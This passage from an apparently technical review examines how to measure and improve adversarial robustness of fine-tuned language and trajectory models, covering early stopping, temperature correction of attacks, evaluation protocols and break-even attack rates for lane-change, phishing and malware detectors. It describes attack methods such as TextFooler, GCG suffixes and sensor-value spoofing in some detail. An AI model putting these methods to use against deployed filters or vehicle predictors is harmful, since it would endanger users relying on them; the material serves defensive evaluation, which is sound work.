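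Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the training inputs instead. Their most precise results come from a 4-million-parameter model trained to continue clean number sequences. They fine-tuned it on sequences in which zeros replaced some of the numbers (2, 4, 0, 8, 0, 12, for example) and had it predict the original numbers.

| Share of numbers replaced in fine-tuning | Accuracy on clean sequences |
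|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

Before this fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers in a test sequence were corrupted. After fine-tuning at a rate of 50%, accuracy didn't fall that far until about 90% of the numbers were corrupted. In this model, higher fine-tuning rates reduced accuracy on uncorrupted sequences and improved tolerance to corruption less than the 50% rate did.

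Fine-tuning at the moderate rate also made the model's response to damage closer to linear. Garg and Beck measured this by moving the model's internal values towards those of the damaged input and comparing the actual change in output with the change predicted from the gradient at the clean input. The prediction error was roughly eight times as large on sequences that the original model got wrong after damage as on those it still got right. This fits the idea that robust models respond smoothly to changes, which is also the reasoning behind flooding.

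The results on real text were less consistent. Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences added. This generally helped, most clearly when the model had to find an answer in a passage, but no single rate of damage was best across tasks. The damage was also random, and an attacker who picks the most damaging words to change, as TextFooler does, can do far more harm. Random damage during training may therefore protect a lane-change predictor against faulty sensors better than against a deliberate attack.

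### The missing comparison with an earlier checkpoint

None of these studies reports a comparison with early stopping tuned for robustness. Liu and colleagues compared models after their tenth epoch. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for four epochs, which is fairly short, but they did not choose that length by attacking checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to ten epochs and searched over learning rates and thresholds, not stopping points. Steger and colleagues compared ways of splitting text, not lengths of training. Garg and Beck came closest, because they fine-tuned for up to 100 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. But they did this for every corruption rate, so all their fine-tuned models used early stopping and its separate effect is unknown.

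Researchers once credited TRADES with a lead that came largely from early stopping, because their comparison lacked an early-stopped baseline. The same mistake could happen here for a method with a small lead. It seems less likely for PURE, since an earlier checkpoint from plain fine-tuning would have to be almost five times as robust to TextFooler as the final model to match it.

The comparison would take little computation for a model of BERT's size. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TextFooler needed about 87 queries per SST-2 sentence against the plain model. At that rate, attacking 500 validation sentences at each of 20 checkpoints takes about 870,000 runs of the model. If training on a sentence takes about three times as much computation as one run, this equals roughly four epochs of training on SST-2. Researchers would need to repeat these attacks for each competing method to judge every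 model at its own best checkpoint.

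## Whether measured robustness reflects the model or the attack

A model can score well under attack because it is hard to mislead, or because the attack failed to find changes that would have misled it. Longer fine-tuning usually makes a classifier more confident, and attacks such as TextFooler use the model's confidence to decide which words to change, so checkpoints from two stopping points could be equally easy to mislead and still get different scores.

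### How high confidence blinds an attacker

A classifier computes a score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Multiplying both scores by 10 makes the gap ten times as large but doesn't change which score is higher. The model therefore makes the same predictions, and the same altered texts mislead it.

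But the attacker sees something very different. The table shows the earlier invented probabilities for the film review that TextFooler attacked, rounded to seven digits as in common number formats.

| Text sent to the model | Score gap | Probability of "negative" | Scores × 10 | Scores × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.000000 | 1.000000 |
| Without "characters" | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1.000000 | 1.000000 |
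| Without "contrived" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.999791 | 1.000000 |

When the scores are ten times as large, the attacker can still tell that "contrived" matters but can't rank the other words. When they are fifty times as large, deleting any of these words seems to have no effect. Trying substitutes doesn't help much either, because a substitute looks useless unless it flips the label by itself. The attacker can no longer combine several small changes, which is how most of these attacks succeed.

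### What happens when the attacker corrects the confidence

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this to real models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on short film reviews for five epochs, with three random seeds, and then enlarged its scores until its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. They ran four attacks on it, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacements.

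They then gave the attacker a simple remedy:

1. Divide the model's scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature. Choose the $T$ that gives the right labels of a validation set the highest likelihood.
2. Attack this rescaled copy of the model.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model. They mislead it too, because rescaling never changes which score is highest.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack, original model | Enlarged scores | Enlarged scores, after the attacker's correction |
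|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |

The apparent gain almost completely disappeared. To check the cause, Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the original and overconfident models. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

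A developer can produce this effect by accident. When the researchers rescaled every training gradient to the same length, a step that some adversarial training methods include, average confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.22%. The correction lowered that accuracy to 18.79%. It also lowered accuracy for one published adversarial training method from 56.54% to 18.36%, hardly better than with no defence.

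The correction requires the model's raw scores, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them. An outside attacker may not have these, but a developer testing their own model does. Attacks that use only the predicted label don't need the correction, because rescaling doesn't change the label.

### Which way the bias runs

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, measured confidence at intervals while they fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5 on four classification tasks. Accuracy and confidence both rose at first. After accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising, on wrong answers as well as right ones. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on food reviews ended with 90.9% accuracy and an average confidence of 98.2% overall and 90.8% on its wrong answers.

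Later checkpoints are therefore likely to be more overconfident, and an attack guided by confidence will tend to miss more of their weaknesses. This would make early stopping look less useful than it is. Suppose two checkpoints both have 90% clean accuracy. An ideal attacker could mislead the earlier one on 60% of all texts and the later one on 70%, so their true accuracies under attack are 30% and 20%. If a real attack finds 95% of the earlier model's weaknesses but only 80% of the later one's, it measures

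$$90 - 0.95 \times 60 = 33\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 90 - 0.80 \times 70 = 34\%.$$

A real advantage of 10 points has become a deficit of 1 point.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the bias is probably much smaller than this. Raina and colleagues also corrected the confidence of their ordinary DeBERTa model, which averaged 97.08%, and its accuracy under TextFooler barely changed, from 17.82% to 17.80%. A RoBERTa model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 had an average confidence of 98.33%, which is 1.67 points short of certainty, compared with 0.04 points for the model with normalised gradients. A few epochs of ordinary training therefore don't seem to make a model confident enough to disrupt these attacks, though dozens of epochs might.

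Confidence on altered text is a better warning sign than confidence on clean text. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) trained RoBERTa to recognise duplicate questions and then gave it unrelated encyclopedia text. Its confidence on that text rose to nearly 100% after three epochs, and was higher throughout training than its confidence on real questions. Altered texts can also look unusual to a model, so it makes sense to measure confidence on them. In the DeBERTa experiment, average confidence on texts altered by PWWS was 86% for the ordinary model and 99.95% for the overconfident one, a much clearer difference than on clean text.

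He et al. also found that LoRA and other methods that preserve more of the pre-trained model gave better-calibrated confidence than full fine-tuning. An uncorrected attack might therefore overstate the robustness of a fully fine-tuned model relative to one tuned with LoRA.

What happens in large language models is less clear. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that a model will be well calibrated on familiar kinds of data after ordinary supervised fine-tuning if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Reinforcement learning can break this calibration. If the theory holds for the lane-change predictor, overconfidence may have had little effect on its scores. But the models Chen and colleagues tested became overconfident under ordinary supervised fine-tuning too, so it would be better to measure the predictor's confidence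 than to assume it is well calibrated.

### When early stopping could look too good

Very low confidence can also keep an attack from finding changes that would fool the model. Raina and colleagues shrank the scores of a DeBERTa model that sorts news articles until the probabilities of the four topics were almost equal, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63% to 59.17%. A barely trained checkpoint might benefit in the same way, but the effect is unlikely to matter in practice. On film reviews, Raina and colleagues' underconfident model averaged 50.00007% confidence, which implies that they had shrunk its scores by a factor of roughly a million. A checkpoint that has learned anything useful has much larger differences between its scores.

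The standard correction also worked poorly on this underconfident film-review model. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 20.98% before the correction and 21.89% after, compared with 17.82% for the original model. Searching for the temperature at which a validation attack did the most damage brought accuracy back down to 17.82%.

A more realistic way for the bias to reverse is a change in training that lowers confidence late in the run. Label smoothing, for example, reduced the average confidence of RoBERTa on SST-2 from 98.33% to 87.88% in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. If a developer introduced it halfway through, an earlier checkpoint could be the more confident one. (This also suggests that the gains from adversarial label smoothing in the previous section were not caused by extreme confidence.)

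Overconfidence and real fragility can occur together. Qin, Wang and colleagues found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that, in image models, the inputs easiest to attack also tend to have poorly calibrated predictions. A late checkpoint may therefore be both easier to mislead and harder for a weak attack to exploit. Its confidence alone can't show which effect is larger, so the attack has to be rerun with the correction.

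Raina and colleagues applied the correction when comparing DeBERTa models trained on film reviews for 5 and 10 epochs. They trained with normalised gradients and stretched the learning-rate schedule to fit the longer run.

| Test | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.56% | 88.34% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 18.76% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 22.39% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 23.45% |
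| BAE | 32.40% | 33.61% |

Longer training did not reduce robustness here and may have slightly improved it, since the gains under DeepWordBug and BAE are larger than the variation between seeds. Robustness could still have peaked before the fifth epoch, as it did within the first three epochs in the image experiments. But the result is evidence against the idea that text classifiers become steadily more fragile as fine-tuning continues.

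### A 2025 benchmark without the correction

The benchmark by Wang and Lin shows how researchers now test defences for text classifiers. Wang and Lin attack whole test sets instead of small samples, and report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the number of queries. But they use TextFooler and TextBugger with default settings, partly because the standard software libraries contain few attacks published after 2020. They don't mention correcting for confidence in their description of the experiments.

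That omission matters because one of its two best defences, from Raina and colleagues, makes models extremely confident. The developer divides the scores by a high temperature during training, so the model has to push them further apart to fit the labels, and then removes the temperature for testing. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler was 56.62% before the correction and 26.83% after it. Ordinary training gave 18.79%, so about 8 points of the apparent 38-point gain were real.

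Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10 with DeBERTa on the same film reviews, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.94% to 47.84%. At the same temperature, Raina and colleagues measured a rise from 18.79% to 23.23% after correction. The training settings differ, but most of Wang and Lin's 38-point gain probably comes from the attack failing.

The query counts don't show whether the defence made the model more robust or only made it harder for the attack to rank words. On SST-2, the defence raised TextFooler's average from 91 to 163 queries for one model. The benchmark treats a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to attack, but an attack that can't rank the words also uses more queries, because it keeps trying words that make no difference.

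### Query limits and borrowed examples

TextFooler needs one query per word to rank the words in a text. For a 20-word sentence, a limit of 50 queries, about the scale of the lane-change attack, leaves 30 for testing substitutes, and a single word can have up to 50 substitutes. With so few queries, the score mostly measures how quickly the attack happens to find a substitute that works. One checkpoint might do better at 50 queries and the other at 500. Plotting accuracy under attack against the query limit shows whether the ranking changes and whether accuracy was still falling when the attack ran out of queries.

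Reusing altered texts from another model saves queries but can't replace a fresh attack. Raina and colleagues took altered texts that had misled their ordinary DeBERTa model and gave them to the overconfident model from the published adversarial training method. When TextFooler had made the changes, the overconfident model classified 52.47% of the texts correctly. Attacking it directly with TextFooler left its accuracy at 56.54% without the correction and 18.36% with it. With BAE, the reused texts lowered accuracy less than a direct attack without the correction did.

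Borrowing altered texts also biases a comparison of stopping points in favour of the checkpoint that the attacker did not target. Borrowed texts are still useful in addition to fresh attacks. The tester can attack each checkpoint separately, then also test it on the texts altered to attack the other. A checkpoint should get credit for a text only if it withstands both versions.

### Attacks that change the meaning

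When an attack changes a model's answer, the new answer is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. Raina and colleagues explain that text attacks limit a proxy for the difference between the original and altered text, because it is hard to measure whether a reader would notice the change. A change within that limit can still alter the meaning. "A cheap thriller" is probably an insult, but "an inexpensive thriller" could be mild praise. A model that changes its answer may therefore have classified the new text correctly, but the attack is still counted as a success.

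This could unfairly favour early stopping. A longer-trained model may have learned the difference between "cheap" and "inexpensive" and so change its answer when an attack swaps them, while a less trained model treats them as the same word and keeps its answer. The longer-trained model would then get a lower robustness score because it distinguishes the words better.

Invalid attacks can also make measured accuracy under attack considerably lower. In the invented example at the start, an attacker misled a model on 69 of 100 reviews and left it with 23% accuracy under attack. If readers decided that a fifth of those 69 altered reviews no longer fit their original label, accuracy under attack could be as high as 37%. It would probably be somewhat lower, because the attacker might have found valid changes for some of those reviews. People who check altered texts should not know which checkpoint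 each one came from.

### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

Even with a perfect attack, the highest score among several checkpoints tends to exaggerate that checkpoint's robustness. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy under attack of 20%, and a developer attacks the same 500 validation texts at each. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.8 points too high on average, or almost 23%. Because the checkpoints share texts, their errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the exaggeration is about 1.9 points.

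This bias favours early stopping whenever someone compares the best of many early checkpoints with one fixed final model. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh texts removes the bias and need not reduce robustness much. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on robust overfitting, selecting a checkpoint on held-out images gave nearly the same result as selecting it on the test set.

The final attack should also differ from the one used for selection. Raina and colleagues found that robustness peaked at similar training temperatures for all four attacks, which suggests that developers can tune the temperature with a single attack. The best stopping time may vary more between attacks. In Yang and Liu's experiments with GPT-2, longer adversarial training made the model more robust to PWWS but much less robust to look-alike characters.

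### Variation between random seeds

Robustness can vary much more between seeds than clean accuracy. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa to recognise paraphrases in MRPC, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.26 points for clean accuracy, 3.92 under TextFooler and 6.11 under DeepWordBug. On film reviews, it was only 0.49 points under TextFooler. Wang and Lin don't report variation between seeds in their main results, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences in their benchmark would reappear in a second run.

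The number of runs needed depends on this variation. When each run provides both checkpoints, the tester should first calculate the difference between them in each run. The table shows how far a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the $t$-distribution, extends on either side of the average difference.

| Number of seeds | Standard deviation of the difference: 1 point | Standard deviation of the difference: 4 points |
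|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | ±9.9 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | ±5.0 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±2.9 |

A 3-point gain like the one in the lane-change study would therefore be convincing with five seeds if the difference varies by about a point between runs. If it varies by 4 points, even ten seeds would barely be enough.

### A minimum protocol for comparing two stopping points

1. Train with at least five seeds and save both checkpoints from each run. Record the learning rate at each one, since it may differ too.
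2. Choose the stopping points, or the rule for finding them, using validation data only. Keep a separate test set for the final scores.
3. Correct each checkpoint's confidence on the validation data, attack the corrected copy, and give the altered texts to the original model. Report average confidence on clean and altered texts.
4. Attack every checkpoint afresh with at least two attacks. One should be an attack that played no part in choosing the stopping points, and one should read only the predicted labels.
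5. Swap the altered texts between the two checkpoints. Count a model as right on a text only if it withstands every version.
6. Give both checkpoints the same query limits, and raise the limits until accuracy under attack stops falling noticeably.
7. Ask people to check a random sample of the successful attacks from each checkpoint for changes in meaning.
8. Report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for every seed, and the average difference between the checkpoints with its confidence interval.

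This is computationally feasible for BERT-sized models and short texts. At 91 queries per sentence, a TextFooler test on 500 SST-2 sentences, at two checkpoints from each of five fine-tuning runs, takes about 455,000 model queries. Higher query limits and a second attack would multiply that number several times.

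## When a specialised predictor should give up accuracy for robustness

Once a developer has fairly measured two checkpoints on clean inputs and under attack, the choice between them depends mostly on how often attackers will alter the inputs and how harmful each kind of error is. Of the two lane-change models, the early-stopped one is the better choice when attackers alter more than 6%, 26% or 40% of inputs, depending on how one counts errors. Some other ways of gaining robustness are worthwhile at much lower attack rates.

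### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Suppose attackers alter a share $p$ of all inputs. Let $C$ be what the more robust model loses on clean inputs and $G$ what it gains on attacked ones. It does better overall when

$$pG > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

The longer-trained model that Wang and Liu tested has an average recall of 92.7% on clean prompts and 80.0% under attack. The early-stopped model has 91.0% and 84.7%, so it loses 1.7 points on clean prompts ($C$) and gains 4.7 points under attack ($G$). It is therefore the better choice when attackers alter more than about 26% of prompts. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other measures.

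| Measure | Early-stopped model's loss on clean prompts | Its gain under attack | It is better when attackers alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, cars that keep their lane | 0 | 18 points | Any prompts at all |
| Average position error at four seconds | 1 cm | 15 cm | More than 6% |
| Average recall | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | More than 26% |
| Average F1 | 2 points | 3 points | More than 40% |
| Recall, cars that change left | 6 points | −5 points | Never |

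The measures give different results because the early-stopped model predicts far fewer false lane changes under attack but misses more left lane changes, with or without an attack. Its advantage is larger in position error than in average recall because false lane changes produce large position errors.

These thresholds are rough. Using the standard errors estimated earlier for 1,000 test items, the 95% interval for the 26% threshold is roughly 5% to 50%. The 6% threshold is even less certain, because it was calculated from a clean difference of only 1 cm, and random changes to the prompts shifted the average error by 4 cm. If the true clean difference were 5 cm, the threshold would be 25%.

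### Real traffic and unequal costs

Average recall treats the three manoeuvres as equally common, which they aren't. The highD recordings contain about 5,600 complete lane changes by 110,000 vehicles, so suppose that 95% of cars keep their lane and 2.5% move each way. Suppose also that missing a lane change costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm about a car that stays in its lane. Per 100 predictions, the early-stopped model then costs $0.125c$ more on clean prompts, because it misses more lane changes. Under attack, it avoids 17.1 false alarms but misses slightly more lane changes, for a net saving of $17.1 - 0.1c$. The break-even share is

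$$p = \frac{0.125\,c}{17.1 + 0.025\,c}.$$

| Cost of a missed lane change, in false alarms | Early-stopped model is better when attackers alter |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 0.7% |
| 10 | More than 7% |
| 50 | More than 34% |
| 100 | More than 64% |
| 171 or more | Never |

The value of $c$ depends on what the car does with the prediction. If it brakes hard whenever it expects another car to cut in, false alarms are dangerous and $c$ is low. If it only eases off slightly, a false alarm does little harm, and the main danger is a missed lane change that ends in a collision.

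The formula assumes that attacks come at random moments, but a deliberate attacker would choose when to attack. Someone who wants to make cars brake unnecessarily will attack when the neighbouring car is staying in its lane, where the early-stopped model gets 94% right and the longer-trained one 76%. Someone who wants to hide a car that is about to cut in from the right will attack before a left lane change, where the early-stopped model gets 70% right and the longer-trained one 75%. Which model is more robust depends on which of these attackers the developer is worried about.

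### Accuracy gains that hide a loss of robustness

Developers who choose by clean accuracy alone can unknowingly make a predictor easier to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, a study from January 2025, fine-tuned ten language models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Each model learned its target task from 600 examples, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks. The researchers attacked the models with TextFooler and with A2T, a faster synonym attack that ranks words by their gradients. The table averages the published results over the three tasks and both attacks. The arrows run from direct training to training with the extra data.

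| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 74.4 → 74.5% | 46.5 → 53.0% | 39.8 → 35.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9 → 74.1% | 49.2 → 50.8% | 36.7 → 36.4% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 76.1 → 76.2% | 41.5 → 49.0% | 44.2 → 38.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0 → 78.7% | 40.6 → 44.7% | 46.2 → 43.6% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 73.7 → 74.9% | 43.9 → 48.8% | 41.5 → 38.5% |
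| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | 74.1 → 76.9% | 40.5 → 45.3% | 43.9 → 42.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 76.2 → 76.4% | 44.2 → 44.8% | 42.5 → 42.2% |
| GPT-2-XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 78.0 → 78.0% | 49.5 → 52.1% | 39.7 → 37.5% |
| Gemma (LoRA) | 2 billion | 75.2 → 75.2% | 55.9 → 56.6% | 33.3 → 32.6% |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 79.4 → 79.4% | 50.0 → 48.8% | 40.0 → 40.8% |

Attack success rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. In 18 of those 25, clean accuracy rose too, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have seen the extra training as an improvement. On gender bias, for instance, GPT-2's clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%. By the break-even formula, the extra training was worthwhile unless attackers altered more than 37% of texts.

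Like the earlier comparison of published models with their fine-tuned versions, these results show that further fine-tuning can reduce robustness in text classifiers. The extra training used a related task, however, so the results don't show the effect of training longer on the same task.

### Larger models

Within each family, the extra data usually reduced robustness less in the larger models. Attack success rose by about 6 points in BERT but by less than 2 in BERT-large, and by about 5 points in GPT-2 but by less than 1 in GPT-2-large. The study concludes that larger models resist this loss better, whereas Wang and Liu thought they were likely to be more susceptible to attack.

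The two conclusions disagree less than they seem to, because both are about how much a score changed. The 13-billion-parameter lane-change model lost more F1 under attack than the 7-billion one but still scored a point higher, so by F1 the larger model is the better choice at any attack rate. The larger bias classifiers lost less from the extra training, but they weren't always the hardest to attack. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma had the lowest accuracy under attack of all ten models, though its size may not be the reason, since it was one of three trained with LoRA.

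In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, updated 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared many more model sizes. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, for three epochs on 20,000 examples of each task. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. Under this attack, the smallest Pythia misclassified almost 100% of the film reviews it had previously classified correctly, while the largest misclassified fewer than 20%. On spam emails, a Pythia with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that compares the lengths of two words.

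Larger models are sometimes more robust, depending on the task, but the trend is noisy even over a thousandfold range of sizes. A comparison of two lane-change models that differ in size by a factor of less than two, with one training run each, provides little evidence about how size affects robustness. A developer who can use the larger model should test both sizes against attacks on the actual task.

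### Adding attacked examples to the training data

The bias study also tested the simple defence of making 10% of the training data adversarial examples. Each model trained on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. The researchers tested the model on each task straight after it trained on that task, and again after all three. These are the results for BERT under A2T.

| Test | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, with adversarial examples | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, with adversarial examples |
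|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, straight after | 78.1% | 75.8% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Political bias, straight after | 69.5% | 69.2% | 45.6% | 48.2% |
| Gender bias, straight after | 70.9% | 68.8% | 50.3% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech, at the end | 69.9% | 69.8% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Political bias, at the end | 62.4% | 68.2% | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Gender bias, at the end | 70.6% | 68.6% | 47.3% | 50.3% |

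The table only partly supports the study's claim that the adversarial examples reduce clean accuracy but significantly raise accuracy under attack, especially on the first dataset. On that dataset, hate speech, accuracy under attack was lower with the adversarial examples both times. On the other two tasks, it ended up about 3 to 4 points higher. Clean accuracy on political bias also rose by almost 6 points, perhaps because the mixed data reduced forgetting. On gender bias, clean accuracy ended up 2 points lower and accuracy under attack 3 points higher, so the adversarial examples improve overall accuracy there only when more than 40% of inputs are attacked.

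The study's other results for this defence need checking before anyone relies on them. On hate speech, BERT's reported clean accuracy of 78.34% and TextFooler's attack success rate of 87.13% imply 10% accuracy under attack, but the study reports 30.43%. In the A2T results with adversarial examples, BERT-large's accuracy under attack is exactly 6.95 points above BERT's in all six measurements, which separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. The claim that larger models gain more from this defence depends on these figures.

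Howe and colleagues got much larger gains by repeating the attack as the model changed. In each round, they created 200 new adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. With $C$ at or near zero, such training is worthwhile even if attacks are very rare, leaving aside the extra computation. Robustness kept improving with more rounds, so stopping this training early would have left the models less robust.

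The protection was narrower than it appears from those figures. It carried over to a weaker attack that also adds text at the end, and in large models it mostly carried over to one that inserts text near the end. But no model reliably withstood the original attack when it added the text at the beginning instead.

### Adversarial training of trajectory predictors

Researchers have tested defences more thoroughly on trajectory predictors that aren't language models and take coordinates instead of text, but do nearly the same job as the lane-change predictor. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who drives a real car along a slightly unusual path, at most a metre from its normal one. The attack raised the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between predicted and true positions, by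 167% on average across three predictors and three datasets.

Trajectron++ was the most accurate predictor of normal paths on one set of urban recordings, with an error of 1.31 m compared with 2.37 m for a simpler design called FQA. Under attack, its error rose to 7.11 m, while FQA's rose to 5.64 m. On these figures, FQA is the better choice only if attackers alter more than 42% of paths. FQA relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it, but for the same reason it predicts curves badly. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that three types of model had similarly small errors on clean data but differed in their sensitivity to attack, so accuracy would not have helped anyone choose the most robust one.

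Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and carries over poorly from one attack goal to another. Instead, they added random changes to the training paths and smoothed all paths before prediction. This reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on normal paths by 11%.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) did use adversarial training in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, and retested the earlier defences on a different dataset. The table gives their results for the predictor AgentFormer when the attacker can move each past position by up to half a metre. The last column comes from the break-even formula.

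| Training | Error, clean | Error, attacked | Better than ordinary training when attackers alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | |
| Random changes and smoothing | 2.17 m | 4.14 m | More than 25% |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | More than 34% |
| Cao and colleagues' full method | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | More than 2% |

Plain adversarial training works badly here partly because AgentFormer makes random draws to generate several possible futures. The randomness adds noise to the gradients used in the training attack, so the attack produces weak examples. Cao and colleagues replaced the random draw with its most likely value during the attack. They also kept training on clean paths, penalised differences between the model's internal summaries of the original and altered paths, and generated extra realistic paths from a simple model of how cars steer.

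Their tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer measured the effect of these additions. Ordinary training gave a clean error of 2.05 m and an attacked error of 6.86 m. Training with the improved attack alone gave 2.61 m and 3.88 m, and training with everything included gave 2.14 m and 3.69 m. The additions removed most of the increase in clean error and made the model slightly more robust, so much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness came from the training method.

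The robust model also improved the car's decisions. When the researchers connected AgentFormer to a planning program and attacked it, the ordinary version led to ten collisions and the robust version to none. The test was small, but it measured collisions, which are closer to what a developer cares about than metres of prediction error.

Doing the same for the lane-change language model would take a lot of computing time. Wang and Liu list adversarial fine-tuning as future work. Their attack needs about 55 runs of the model per sample, or 5.5 million runs for one pass through 100,000 training samples. At the speed Peng and colleagues reported for their 13-billion-parameter model, that would take about 53 days on one machine. Attacking only a tenth of the samples, as in the bias study, would take five or six days.

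### Fraud, medicine and finance

The likely rate of attack differs greatly between fields. Few drivers will ever encounter someone who spoofs their car's sensors, but everyone who sends a phishing email is trying to get past a filter.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested general chatbots that were prompted but not fine-tuned. On a balanced set of emails, GPT-4o was 95% accurate and Grok-3 was 88% accurate. Both recognised all 189 phishing emails in a separate set. After an attacker rewrote these emails, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. If all errors count equally, Grok-3 is the better filter only when attackers rewrite more than about 62% of all emails. If only missed phishing counts, Grok-3 does at least as well as GPT-4o on these 189 emails, whether or not they are rewritten. But the attacked set contained no legitimate emails, so a filter that labelled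 every email as phishing would also have scored perfectly.

A fine-tuned filter may not have to give up accuracy for robustness. Sajad (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on attacked embeddings and on emails with random character errors. Sajad reports that the resulting model was more accurate and more resilient than DistilBERT after standard fine-tuning.

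Malware detectors also face constant attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares adversarial training with a defence that needs less computing. That defence detected 93.0% of malware and had an attack success rate of 34.4%, while adversarial training detected 91.8% and had an attack success rate of 28.6%. If those success rates count only malware that the detector had caught, adversarial training finds more malware overall once attackers disguise more than about a fifth of it. They probably disguise far more than that, but adversarial training had 5.7 times the computing overhead.

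Comparing detectors by attack success rate can be unfair, because a detector that catches only the most obvious malware has fewer borderline detections for an attack to overturn. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore compares detectors only on samples that all of them catch. The same method could work for comparing an early and a late checkpoint, although it leaves out the harder inputs that only the better model gets right.

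Deliberate attacks on a classifier of medical papers are unlikely, and unfamiliar topics are the bigger problem. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, found that a fine-tuned classifier had failed to recognise a randomised trial of an eye anaesthetic because it gave too much weight to words about the topic. They replaced the names of drugs, diseases and similar terms with general labels in half of the training papers, and in a further variant also discouraged the model from encoding a paper's topic. They conclude that such training can reduce the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness if it suppresses only features that don't define the study type. Their test replaced medical terms without searching for the most damaging change, so it is closer to a test of robustness to distribution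 shift than of robustness to attack.

A model can also be too stable. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that FinBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned on financial text, kept its original label for 90.85% of 317 news sentences after their financial meaning was reversed. A lane-change model that was as insensitive to figures would look very robust to an attack that alters one number by 10%. Anyone who selects a checkpoint for robustness should therefore also test it on changes that ought to alter the answer, such as moving the car ahead on the left from 103 m away to 10 m.

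### Checking the inputs instead

A developer can leave the model unchanged and make it harder for attackers to feed it false data. Wang and Liu suggest validating inputs and adding redundancy checks for the features their attack exploited most.

Their attack should be fairly easy to catch in this way because it alters only one number. If the attacker raises the reported speed of the car ahead from 85 to 94 km/h, the reported distance to that car should grow by an extra 2.4 m every second, but it won't. The language model can't detect the contradiction because the prompt contains no history for neighbouring cars, but the car's other software could. An attacker would have to falsify speed and distance together over time to evade this check.

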